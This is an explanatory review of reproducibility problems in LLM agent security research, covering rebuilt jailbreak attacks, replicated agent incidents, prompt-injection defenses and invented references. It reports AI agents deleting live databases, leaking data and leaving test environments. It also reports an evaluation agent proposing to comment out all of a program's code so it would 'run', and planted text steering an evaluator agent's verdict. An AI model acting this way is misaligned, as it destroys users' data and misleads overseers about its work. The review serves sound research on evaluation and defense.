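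Researchers who use a model through an unofficial reseller may not know which model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found their addresses in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The team tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. Scores for harmful output were sometimes well below those of the official model and sometimes nearly double. The check is probabilistic, and the team did not show that any particular paper was wrong. But an attack success rate measured through such a service may belong to a different model, and peer reviewers are unlikely to notice. In these cases the released code was more informative than peer review because it contained the service's address.

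Because hosted models can be withdrawn, authors can report each model's identifier, access route and dates, and save the outputs. They can also include an open-weight model and specify the exact file, so that at least one of their results can still be repeated after the hosted models are gone.

### Small models and single prompts

The surrogate fallacy is common in security research because small open-weight models take little compute to test and are easy to inspect. For example, a researcher might test an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and claim that it works on GPT models. Reviewers marked the pitfall as fully present only when a paper made such a claim explicitly, and as partly present when the generalization was vaguer.

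The secret-key tests show why claims that a result applies to other models need evidence. CodeLlama 7B is a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, yet the unquantized copies from Ollama had attack success rates of 18% and 6%. If two closely related models of the same size can differ by a factor of three, a result on either one is a poor estimate for a much larger model from another company, though it can still justify testing that model.

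Prompt sensitivity means that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. Evertz and colleagues marked a paper down if it used one prompt for every model without justification, or if it tested robustness with only a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant." Product developers usually write more specific instructions, so a generic prompt may make a model look more vulnerable than it would be in use.

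The rule about using one prompt is more debatable. A shared prompt keeps the comparison controlled, and tuning prompts separately can favor whichever model gets the most effort. Reporting results for several prompts on every model avoids this bias and shows whether the ranking depends on the wording.

### What happens when test data leaks

A model that has already seen the test answers will score higher than it should. Evertz and colleagues measured this effect by training a small model to spot vulnerable code and adding part of the test set to its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount added.

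They then looked for the same problem in seven existing models, four of them proprietary. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from a public dataset, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. Further training meant to make GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal memorized text didn't help either.

A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so this doesn't rule out leakage. But it weakens the case for assuming leakage whenever a dataset was public before a model's training ended, the kind of reasoning behind many of the 27 "likely present" ratings for this pitfall.

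In agent security, leakage could make a model look safer instead of more capable. A model trained on a benchmark's injections might learn to ignore those particular texts, so a low ASR on an old public benchmark is less reassuring than the same rate on new attacks.

Two other case studies matter less for agents. In one, about half of the vulnerable functions in three datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the input limit of some models in the reviewed papers. In the other, a small model trained repeatedly on code it had generated became less stable over ten generations.

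### Does review improve a preprint?

*Chasing Shadows* shows that papers often pass peer review with these pitfalls. It had no comparison group of preprints, so it can't show how many others the reviewers caught, or whether reviewed papers have fewer pitfalls than unreviewed ones. Its sample also ends in 2024, before most papers on agent security appeared.

A pitfall doesn't make a result false. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unspecified version of GPT-4 may well work on every version. Evertz and colleagues present their experiments as examples of what can go wrong, not as estimates of the error in a typical paper. They chose not to say which papers had which pitfalls, so readers can't use the study to judge a particular paper.

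*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) reports very little difference between the texts of arXiv preprints and the journal articles they became, even for the first preprint versions. But similar wording doesn't mean the numbers were right, since correcting one number could reverse a conclusion while barely changing the text. The study also predates research on LLM agents, and it is still unclear how review affects the numbers in that field.

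### What artifact evaluation checks

An artifact is the code, data or other material behind a paper. Many security conferences ask a committee to evaluate artifacts, usually after reviewers accept the paper. The committee awards up to three badges, one each for material that is available, works, and reproduces the main results.

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required only the availability check. Authors had to share their material permanently or give reviewers a convincing reason not to, such as the danger of releasing an unpatched exploit. They could choose whether to have evaluators check that the code works and reproduces the results. At least two evaluators examined each artifact and could ask the authors for help. Their decisions came seven to eight weeks after the final papers were due, too late to change any numbers in those papers.

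A "code available" badge does not guarantee that anyone on the committee ran the code. A public tally of USENIX Security artifacts for 2025 lists 394 as available, but only 150 as having reproduced results.

The badge for reproduced results is much stronger evidence. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a paper can earn it only if evaluators can repeat the experiments and get results that support the main claims. Evaluators still have to decide how closely their results must match the paper's. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), badge criteria describe what each badge represents but not how to verify it, so evaluators rely on personal experience.

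Even when a rerun reproduces an agent security paper's numbers exactly, the most important questions remain open, because the rerun repeats any undelivered injections, faulty judging or weak attacks in the original experiment. Evaluators who check that the code supports the paper's numbers do not check whether the experiment supports its conclusion.

Reviewers who award artifact badges don't necessarily check the paper's text. *Chasing Shadows* earned all three badges, yet it reports eight of 72 papers as 15.3% instead of 11.1%. It also gives the share of functions longer than 512 tokens as 49.3% in the text and 52.8% in a table. Neither slip affects its conclusions.

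In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) point out that working code shows that a program can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. They propose that an independent service sign a record of each run, including the code, settings and output, so that authors can't alter it later. This would make results harder to fabricate, but the service would also sign the output of a broken harness, because that run did take place.

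### How well badges hold up

Researchers disagree about whether artifact evaluation improves code, partly because they describe the same evidence differently. Keita and Homan cite a study of about 750 machine learning papers at security conferences as finding no significant improvement. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite it as showing that evaluation helps. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by the study's lead author and a partly new team, reports that the earlier study found signs of improvement but had too little data for a meaningful test.

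Their newer study covers two conferences with artifact evaluation committees. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than others, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, they could have been anywhere from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely to run. ACSAC's process lasts a month and gives authors several chances to fix problems, which may explain its better result. But authors choose whether to submit their artifacts, and those with working code have more reason to do so, so the gap doesn't prove that evaluation made artifacts more likely to run.

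Artifacts can also stop working after they earn a badge. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to run 97 artifacts with the top badge and got 43 working. Some of the rest had missing parts or needed special equipment. Three had stopped working within four months of their evaluation, as Ballon (2026) reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*. Code that no longer runs may have worked when the committee tested it, so its failure makes the paper harder to check but isn't evidence that the results were wrong.

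An artifact badge doesn't mean the code is safe to run. Rani and Rossow used automated tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from four top security conferences. About 45% of the warnings they reviewed were relevant to security, at least under some conditions of reuse. Anyone running an attack paper's code should use an isolated machine without real passwords or accounts.

### Can language models do the checking?

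Artifact evaluation takes a lot of volunteer time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In March 2026, *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, by Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, tested a system that estimates from a paper's text and instructions whether its code will run, then has an LLM agent try to install and run it. The researchers compared the system's verdicts with those of people who had tried the same artifacts.

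The system correctly classified 72.2% of 126 papers by whether their code ran. The code failed to run for 73.8% of them, so always answering "doesn't run" would have been slightly more accurate. The system classified 20 artifacts as running, nine of them correctly, and missed 24 of the 33 that people had been able to run.

The first stage, tested separately on 130 papers, was meant to save effort by rejecting hopeless cases. It rejected only six papers, three of which had working code. Heye and colleagues emphasize that it kept almost 95% of the runnable artifacts, but it also kept about 95% of all the papers.

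The agent was better at assisting evaluators than at judging artifacts. In a larger test, it set up 23 of the 82 artifacts that people had managed to run, which could save evaluators some tedious work. When it failed, it left a log of what had gone wrong. But during development, it once proposed getting a program to run by turning all of its code into comments, which a computer ignores, so the program would have finished without an error but done nothing.

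Another part of the system looks for flaws in a paper's methods. It detected seven of ten known pitfalls with at least 90% accuracy, but the dataset contained only 30 papers, some of which the team had used to build the detector. It did little better than guessing on an eighth pitfall, and the dataset had too few examples to test the other two.

These results provide little evidence of what the best current agents could do. The system used Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that were already old when the study appeared. The study also tested only whether code ran, not whether it reproduced the published numbers, so even a perfect score would not have justified the strongest badge.

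Agents built on better models would still be exposed to indirect prompt injection, an attack studied in the papers they evaluate, because they read a stranger's code and instructions. An author could plant text there asking for a favorable verdict. Heye and colleagues expect this to be rare and rely on isolated environments and human experts to limit the damage. Isolation protects the evaluator's computer, but planted text could still change the verdict, so someone has to check what the agent actually ran.

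## What replication attempts have found

Rebuilding an experiment takes much more work than rerunning the authors' code. In 2026, several researchers used AI agents to do most of the rebuilding.

### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt

In *Jailbreak Foundry* (posted in February 2026, revised in July), Fang, Zheng and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks. One model reads a paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. The second model then corrects any deviations, for a limited number of rounds. The agents could also read the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

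The team tested each rebuilt attack on the same model and harmful requests as in the original paper and, where feasible, with the same judge. On average, the new attack success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published one. Large errors in opposite directions could also produce an average near zero, so the mean absolute gap, 5.7 points, is more informative. The gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. In the team's table, 18 of the 30 rebuilt attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

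Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. More than half of the new rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test used 50 requests. With 50 requests, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

These results are evidence against dismissing the whole literature. If researchers often invented their success rates, or published the luckiest of many runs, most of the rebuilt attacks should have fallen far short of the published rates. The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone are especially useful because the agents could not copy a hidden mistake from the original code. Their success rates averaged 4.5 percentage points below the published ones, and the largest shortfall was 11.8 points.

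This evidence covers a narrow part of the field, though. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, a similar collection, and tested one setting from each. They don't give the number of eligible papers, so we can't tell from these thirty how often a rebuild fails outright. All thirty attacks are jailbreaks that send text to a model and read the reply. An injection test also needs tools, a simulated environment and a rule for scoring actions, and a rebuild can get any of these wrong.

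A one-sided repair step also raised the average gap. When a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the published rate, another coding agent looked for the cause and patched the code. The system kept the patched version if it did at least as well. According to the paper, this raised the rates of six attacks by 8.6 points on average, which adds about 1.7 points to the mean over all thirty. Without the repairs, the mean gap would have been about −1.5 points. That is still small, so the main conclusion holds, but the near-zero gap of +0.26 is partly a result of the repair step.

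Attacks that scored too high got no such repair. The rebuilt version of one attack, SATA-MLM, succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% in the original paper. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries, which means they built a better attack rather than reproducing the published one. The 15 attacks with published rates above 90% lost 3.2 points on average, while the other 15 gained 3.7, a difference the overall average hides. Rates near 100% have little room to rise, and unusually high results tend to fall on a second measurement, so the drop is not a sign of misconduct, but it does suggest reading a published 97% as probably around 90%.

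For three attacks, the gap printed in the paper doesn't match the two rates beside it. The 0.26 agrees with the rates, but the 5.7 matches the misprinted gaps and should be 5.9.

### When the rebuilder is at fault

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code and once from the paper alone. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The largest difference was for an attack called GTA, which matched its published 100% with the code but fell 48.6 points, to about 51%, without it. Someone who had worked only from the text might have accused the paper of exaggerating.

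The result also depended on which AI did the rebuilding. When the team used a different planning model, GTA's rate fell from 100% to 46%, even though the agents still had the original code. The rate was 94% with no planning model. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone has ruled out mistakes in the replication.

Chance can make a rerun fail even when nothing has changed. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran the same attacking agent against the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times with each of four models. The agent fully succeeded in 85 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 61 with Claude Sonnet 4, 56 with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with a small Qwen model. At these rates, a single rerun with GPT-4o-mini would fail 44% of the time, and five reruns in a row with the Qwen model would all fail about 24% of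 the time.

An outage at Anthropic also cut short 39 of the Claude runs. The 61 successes and 39 interrupted runs add up to 100, so every uninterrupted run may have succeeded. A reader who saw only "61%" would attribute failures to the model that the outage may have caused.

### The right number for the wrong quantity

The team kept the original judges where it could, so a matching success rate doesn't show that the judge was right. DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, had a published success rate of 41.6% on GPT-4, and the rebuilt version scored 42.0%, again with GPT-4 as judge. That is a close match, but Nguyen and colleagues' three judges disagreed widely on this attack.

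A reproduced success rate can also be out of date. Fang and colleagues ran all thirty attacks on ten models with one judge. TAP, an attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o and scored 86% when rebuilt, but it never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Five other attacks also scored 0% on GPT-5.1, but one reached 94%, so the newer model was not immune to every attack. The original TAP result seems sound for GPT-4o but is nearly useless as evidence about language models in general.

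### Incident reports tested against a control

Researchers also cite news reports of agents that deleted databases or leaked files. These reports usually name a cause, but the outcome alone can't confirm it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with ROGUE-AI, a system that uses AI agents to collect reports, check them and rebuild the incidents offline.

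The agents collected 253 incidents and compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One conflict involved a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. AI agents had written the records, so they, rather than journalists, may have introduced some of the 76 errors.

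Wang and colleagues then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication has two versions of the same simulated environment. One contains the hazard reported as the cause of the incident. The other, called a matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard.

The main example is an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database while it was supposed to change nothing. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In the replication, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function, and the software's tests use the live database. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. The control has the same task, instructions and reason to run the tests, but the tests use a temporary database, so only the shared database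 can explain a difference in how often the records are deleted.

For a given model, the quantity of interest is:

effect of the hazard = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

As in a clinical trial, the experimenter sets the hazard in both cases instead of comparing incidents that happened to differ. For prompt injections, the control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length in the same position.

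Before the tests, a reckless script must cause harm in the first version but not in the control, and a careful script must cause no harm in either. A model from a different vendor than the builder's checks that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard and that the builder hasn't added any pressure that the report leaves out. After each run, code inspects the files, payments or sent messages to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

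Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it. These rates come from the main runs, before any failed replication was repaired. They are the study's strongest evidence because the control runs test whether agents given these tasks would cause such harm anyway.

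Some controls were imperfect. In seven replications that reproduced the harm, the control differed from the test version in other ways besides the hazard. In two others, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Neither problem affects enough replications to explain the overall gap.

### How 53% became 89%

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, according to its abstract. It counted a replication as successful if any run caused harm, so the 89% is compatible with harm in only 18% to 33% of runs. Each replication usually had 15 runs, three on each of five models. If each run had a 5% chance of causing harm, at least one of the 15 would do so 54% of the time.

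The 89% also includes results from a repair loop. In the main runs, 51 of the 108 replications caused no harm. AI agents read the transcripts of these 51 and judged whether the model or the replication was responsible. Then either older or weaker models tried the replication, or a builder changed it and the models tried again.

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, significantly more often than in the control | 32 |
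| Harm in the main runs, difference from the control not significant | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, no finished control | 2 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models, replication unchanged | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds of the loop | 16 |
| No harm in any round | 12 |

Current models reproduced 57 of the 108 cases (53%) before the repairs, and 32 (30%) met the study's own statistical standard. The repair loop added another 39. In 23 of those, an older or weaker model made the mistake, which may well confirm the original report but is not evidence about current agents.

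The remaining 16 need more caution. Three worked once the agent had more turns, and eight worked after the builder added a missing detail about the product, such as an interface that automatically loads images and so sends data to the attacker. The paper's rule allowed changes to restore only details stated in the report, yet the paper describes the eight added details as ones the reports left out. They may still be accurate, but a builder who can choose the missing details has more ways to make a replication succeed.

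Like Fang and colleagues, the team repaired only the replications that had failed, but it also made the same changes to the controls. If a change had made harm easy even without the hazard, harm would probably have appeared in the control runs too. In five of the repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its ten runs with the hazard and in none of 100 control runs.

### What the failed replications had in common

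Most of the 12 replications that never caused harm lacked context. Seven were of incidents involving deleted data or damaged cloud systems, where the reports included the harmful command but little of the earlier conversation or tool outputs that led to it. Three were of incidents in which agents left a test environment, but the rebuilt tasks gave the agents no reason to leave. In the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized prompt injections as attacks and refused the injected requests. Wang and colleagues write that a failed replication doesn't show that a report is false.

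Twelve replications rebuilt published injection attacks on real products. The attacks caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs with the five current models. However, the injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged runs, so in the other 58 the agent had no attack to resist. After the team repaired the tests and retried eight attacks, GPT-4.1-mini fell for five, and each current model fell for between zero and four. A researcher who tried the old exploits once on a new model would have found almost nothing and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The attacks would have failed partly because models have improved and partly because the test was broken.

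Results for individual incidents are less reliable than the totals. To test its builders, the team asked a different model to rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at similar rates on both sets, in 11 of 30 runs on the new versions and 11 of 33 on the old ones, but the two versions matched in only 6 of 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. Results also vary by model. The paper reports that current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs on the Replit incident, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 66 runs.

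### From running to verified

Some papers claim that AI agents can confirm a known software vulnerability by triggering it. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, August 2026) examines the code and data behind such papers and separates several levels of evidence that authors often merge into one claim of success.

| Level | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The public can reach the artifact | 59 of 104 papers |
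| Runnable | The stated procedure runs to the end | 10 of 18 sampled papers, 11 after minor repairs |
| Produces a signal | A run ends in a crash or a success message | 34 of 87 runs |
| Matches | The signal fits the description of the vulnerability | 23 of those 34 |
| Disappears after the fix | A patched version of the software gives no signal | 10 of 30 cases with a verdict |
| Disappears with harmless input | Ordinary input gives no signal | 9 of 19 cases tested |
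| Confirmed | The signal passes all of the last three checks | 2 cases |

Only the first two rows are counts of papers. The rest come from a single benchmark of 102 cases, so the table can't show what share of all such systems would reach the top level.

The test on patched software works like the matched control in ROGUE-AI. A program meant to trigger a flaw should do nothing in a version where the developers have fixed that flaw. In one case, a test of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, crashed the vulnerable version as expected. It also crashed the fixed version, because the test misused a function in a way that crashes any version. Repeating the test on only the vulnerable version would have produced the same crash every time, without revealing the mistake.

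Some tests targeted the wrong flaw. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained a different vulnerability identifier from the one on its folder. Chen found that some of these scripts did test the other flaw, so the mismatch was not always just a labeling error.

The low number of confirmed cases partly reflects unfinished work. Several signals had no patched version to test against or no check with harmless input. If every missing check had passed, nine of the 34 signals could have been confirmed. Some of the 20 failures on "patched" software are also doubtful, because the software sources for a few old systems no longer supplied a fix, so the software may still have been vulnerable. Chen, who worked alone, calls the results exploratory. The original benchmark listed only 71 of its 102 cases as successes, and it marked the check against the vulnerability's description as absent for nearly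 all of those.

### Three defenses marked "non-replicable"

A failed replication is sometimes reported only in a footnote. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce three rival defenses, MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL. Their main AgentDojo table lists these defenses with their published figures and marks them as "non-replicable baselines".

The footnote shows that a competent team tried and did not get the same results. But it doesn't give the rates the team measured, the settings it used or even the direction of the difference. The footnote would be justified whether the team measured a success rate of 2% or 40% for MELON instead of 0.95%. The cause could be missing code, a different model version, an error by the team or an exaggerated original result, and the footnote doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

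A defense labeled "non-replicable" may still have run. The same paper reports that CaMeL took about two and a half times as long as the Sanitizer on two AgentDojo suites, so the team had a working copy. The team also ran PromptArmor in its staged test on the Slack suite, where the first stage succeeded in 8% of cases. This is far above the published 0.47%, but Slack has only 105 of the 949 cases. If PromptArmor had stopped every attack in the other suites, the overall rate would be about 0.9%, close to the published figure.

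Bhagwatkar and colleagues were generous to the three rival defenses in copying their published rates, which are all below 1%. But the team could not confirm those rates, and published figures can disagree. *PromptArmor* (2025) lists an attack success rate of 3.18% for MELON on AgentDojo, more than three times the 0.95% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table. The best solution would have been to print the published and measured rates side by side with the settings for each, as Fang and colleagues did for their thirty attacks.

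Other teams have since got these defenses to work, with mixed results. *AutoDojo* reports static attack success rates between 0% and 6.4% for CaMeL and a related defense, DRIFT, across five models, compared with 50.4% for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results support CaMeL's low published rate against static attacks. MELON's rate also stayed low in most of the static tests by Nasr and colleagues, but not against their adaptive search.

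*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a test in which a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of original benchmark cases even without a defense, so all the defenses would have looked perfect on those cases. On newly written cases, the attack success rate was 17.5% with no defense, 2.5% with CaMeL, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 20% with MELON. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between MELON and no defense would be a single case. The results are consistent with CaMeL and PromptArmor helping on new attacks, but don't suggest that MELON did. However, the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

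A smaller test by an outside team found that Progent, the defense that limits an agent's privileges, greatly reduced both successful attacks and task completion. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defense did no better, at 2.6%. Task completion fell from about 45% to 26%. The test used one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack, and it left out the travel suite because the agent kept getting stuck in loops.

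### How original authors respond

The developers of MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL do not appear to have replied publicly to the "non-replicable" label. The footnote gives little detail for them to respond to.

Developers respond better to specific corrections. AgentDojo's maintainers have adopted most of the bug fixes from the U.S. government's copy, according to the Department of Commerce. A bug report identifies a task and a wrong result, so the maintainers can check it in minutes. Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers responded to the adaptive retests by building a stronger defense. In both cases, the critics had published something the original developers could test.

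### What AI-run replication costs

Fang and colleagues' system took 28.2 minutes on average to rebuild a jailbreak. In a sample of 12 attacks, it used 3.86 million tokens per attack, but 3.24 million of these came from a cache, which makes them much cheaper to process. Wang and colleagues put the cost of replicating one incident at $3.28, including tests on five models. Their itemized costs for the whole study total about $264. They also cite CVE-Genie, an earlier system that reproduced 428 of 841 software vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each.

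These figures leave out the time researchers spent designing the systems and settling cases that the agents could not. Access can also be a problem. When Wang and colleagues tried a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies for 30 of the 108 replications, and a setup error removed 15 more. Counting the empty replies as safe behavior would have made the model look safer than the evidence supported.

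A replication attempt now costs a few dollars, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave an important result unchecked. But the low cost also makes it easier to keep trying until a replication succeeds. Replicators should therefore report their first result, before any repairs, alongside the final one, and successes deserve the same scrutiny as failures.

| Study | What was repeated | Whose settings | Outcome |
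|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 30 jailbreaks, with new code | The original papers' models and data, and mostly their judges | Mean gap +0.26 points; mean absolute gap about 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 96 incidents, in 108 replications | Facts from the reports, neutral defaults for gaps, current models | Harm in 57 replications at first, 96 after the repair loop |
| Chen | 18 papers' artifacts and 102 cases from one benchmark | The original code, with Chen's own checks | 11 artifacts ran; 2 cases confirmed |
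| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL | Not given for the failed attempts | Not fully reproduced; published rates copied |
| *AutoDojo* | CaMeL and DRIFT against static attacks | Three AgentDojo suites, five models | Attack success of 0% to 6.4% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL, PromptArmor and MELON | New cases, recent model | Attack success of 2.5%, 7.5% and 20%, against 17.5% undefended |
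| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | Progent | AgentDojo without the travel suite, one weak model | Attack success down from 25.8% to 4.2% |
| Erdem | One attack setup, 100 times per model | Erdem's own, held constant | 25 to 85 full successes, depending on the model |

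## Machine-written papers, invented references and untraceable statistics

The AI tools that make experiments easy to replicate also make papers easy to produce, including papers about experiments that went badly or never took place. Readers often respond by asking whether a machine wrote the text, which conflates four different issues.

| What happened | What can reveal it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
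| A model polished the authors' prose | Disclosure, earlier drafts, sometimes a text detector | Nearly everything about the research |
| A model wrote the text | Disclosure, a text detector, leftover chatbot remarks | Whether anyone checked it, and whether the results are real |
| An AI agent ran the experiments | Disclosure, the history of the code, logs of the runs | Whether the experiments were any good |
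| A person or a model invented the data | Missing or contradictory traces, reruns that fail badly, sometimes impossible arithmetic | Who did it, and whether they meant to |

Invented data matter most to a reader and are the hardest to detect from the paper alone. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) points out that unsupported content is difficult to assess from a paper's technical statements. Researchers have therefore counted invented references instead, because they can check whether a cited work exists.

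### An audit of 111 million references

The largest count is from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

They searched for each reference's title in two large research catalogs, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works and to help repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted any title that had a clear record there or that several papers had cited.

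The references that remained still included ordinary mistakes and obscure but real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. Their regression estimates, in simplified form:

share of invented references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

The subtraction removes any error that the software makes at a constant rate. But it can't identify which references are invented, and it would wrongly count any other change since 2022 that made real works harder to find.

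| Source | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is a projection based on trends up to August. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers and seems to have scaled up the result. The SSRN number looks too low, since 1.91% of an average month's references there would be about 7,500. SSRN's August data may have been incomplete. The total is a reasonable guide to the size of the problem, but it isn't accurate to six digits.

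Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) places the total of nearly 150,000 references in preprints, but most of that total comes from the estimate for journal articles.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rates are higher in computer science and the social sciences, in papers whose abstracts resemble machine-written text, and in papers by small teams. Last authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% less by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published nothing by then.

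Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so an estimated 78.8% of invented references still reached the site. arXiv doesn't ask moderators to audit bibliographies, so this figure is a poor measure of their work. Journals, which have more time, did little better. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

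Some invented references now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A frequently cited one could therefore pass the audit's last check as a real work.

### Why the audits disagree

Another audit of a similar size, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found far fewer invented references. At least one appeared in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares this audit with the May audit.

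The affected papers had about 1.4 invented references each, so the 2025 rate is roughly 3 invented references per 1,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about 140 per 1,000. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references that carried a standard identifier, so they would miss invented references without one, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate may include real works missing from the catalogs. Both audits found a steep rise, which is better established than either rate.

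Extracting references from PDF files can produce much larger errors. In the first version of a 2026 preprint, İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. In the revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, İlter (2026) attributed the figure mainly to the audit software. Of the 939 flagged citations, 208 didn't match any reference in the papers' bibliographies, and none of the other 731 was invented. A new check of the source files found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations.

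The 17.0% was therefore about 120 times too high, and a reader could have discovered this by looking up a few dozen of the phantoms. İlter's correction is also a good example of how an author should handle such an error.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant audit for computer security. It examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues. Software flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen people spent about a month checking them by hand and found that only 739 were invalid. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

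The share of papers with an invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Language models may well explain the increase, but they can't explain the full 1.61%, because people were misciting papers long before these models existed. The figures also combine security and AI research. In a survey by the same team, 76.7% of reviewers admitted they don't check references thoroughly.

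Invented references also appear in neighboring fields. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) attributes most of the suspicious references to ordinary irregularities, but lists 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

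Audits that compare only titles, such as those by Zhao's and Xu's teams, miss references that attach false details to a real title. GPTZero, which sells detection software, found one in a 2025 NeurIPS paper about a simulator for AI agents. The reference gives the correct title of a well-known paper on web agents but lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Comparing authors automatically doesn't reliably catch these references either. In İlter's second audit, that test flagged only two of nine references that mixed real and false details.

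### How much of arXiv do machines write?

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Elazar and Antoniak, January 2026) estimated the share of machine-written papers on arXiv, mostly from titles and abstracts. It used two detectors. Alpha estimates the share for a group of papers from the adjectives in them, and Pangram, a commercial product, classifies individual texts.

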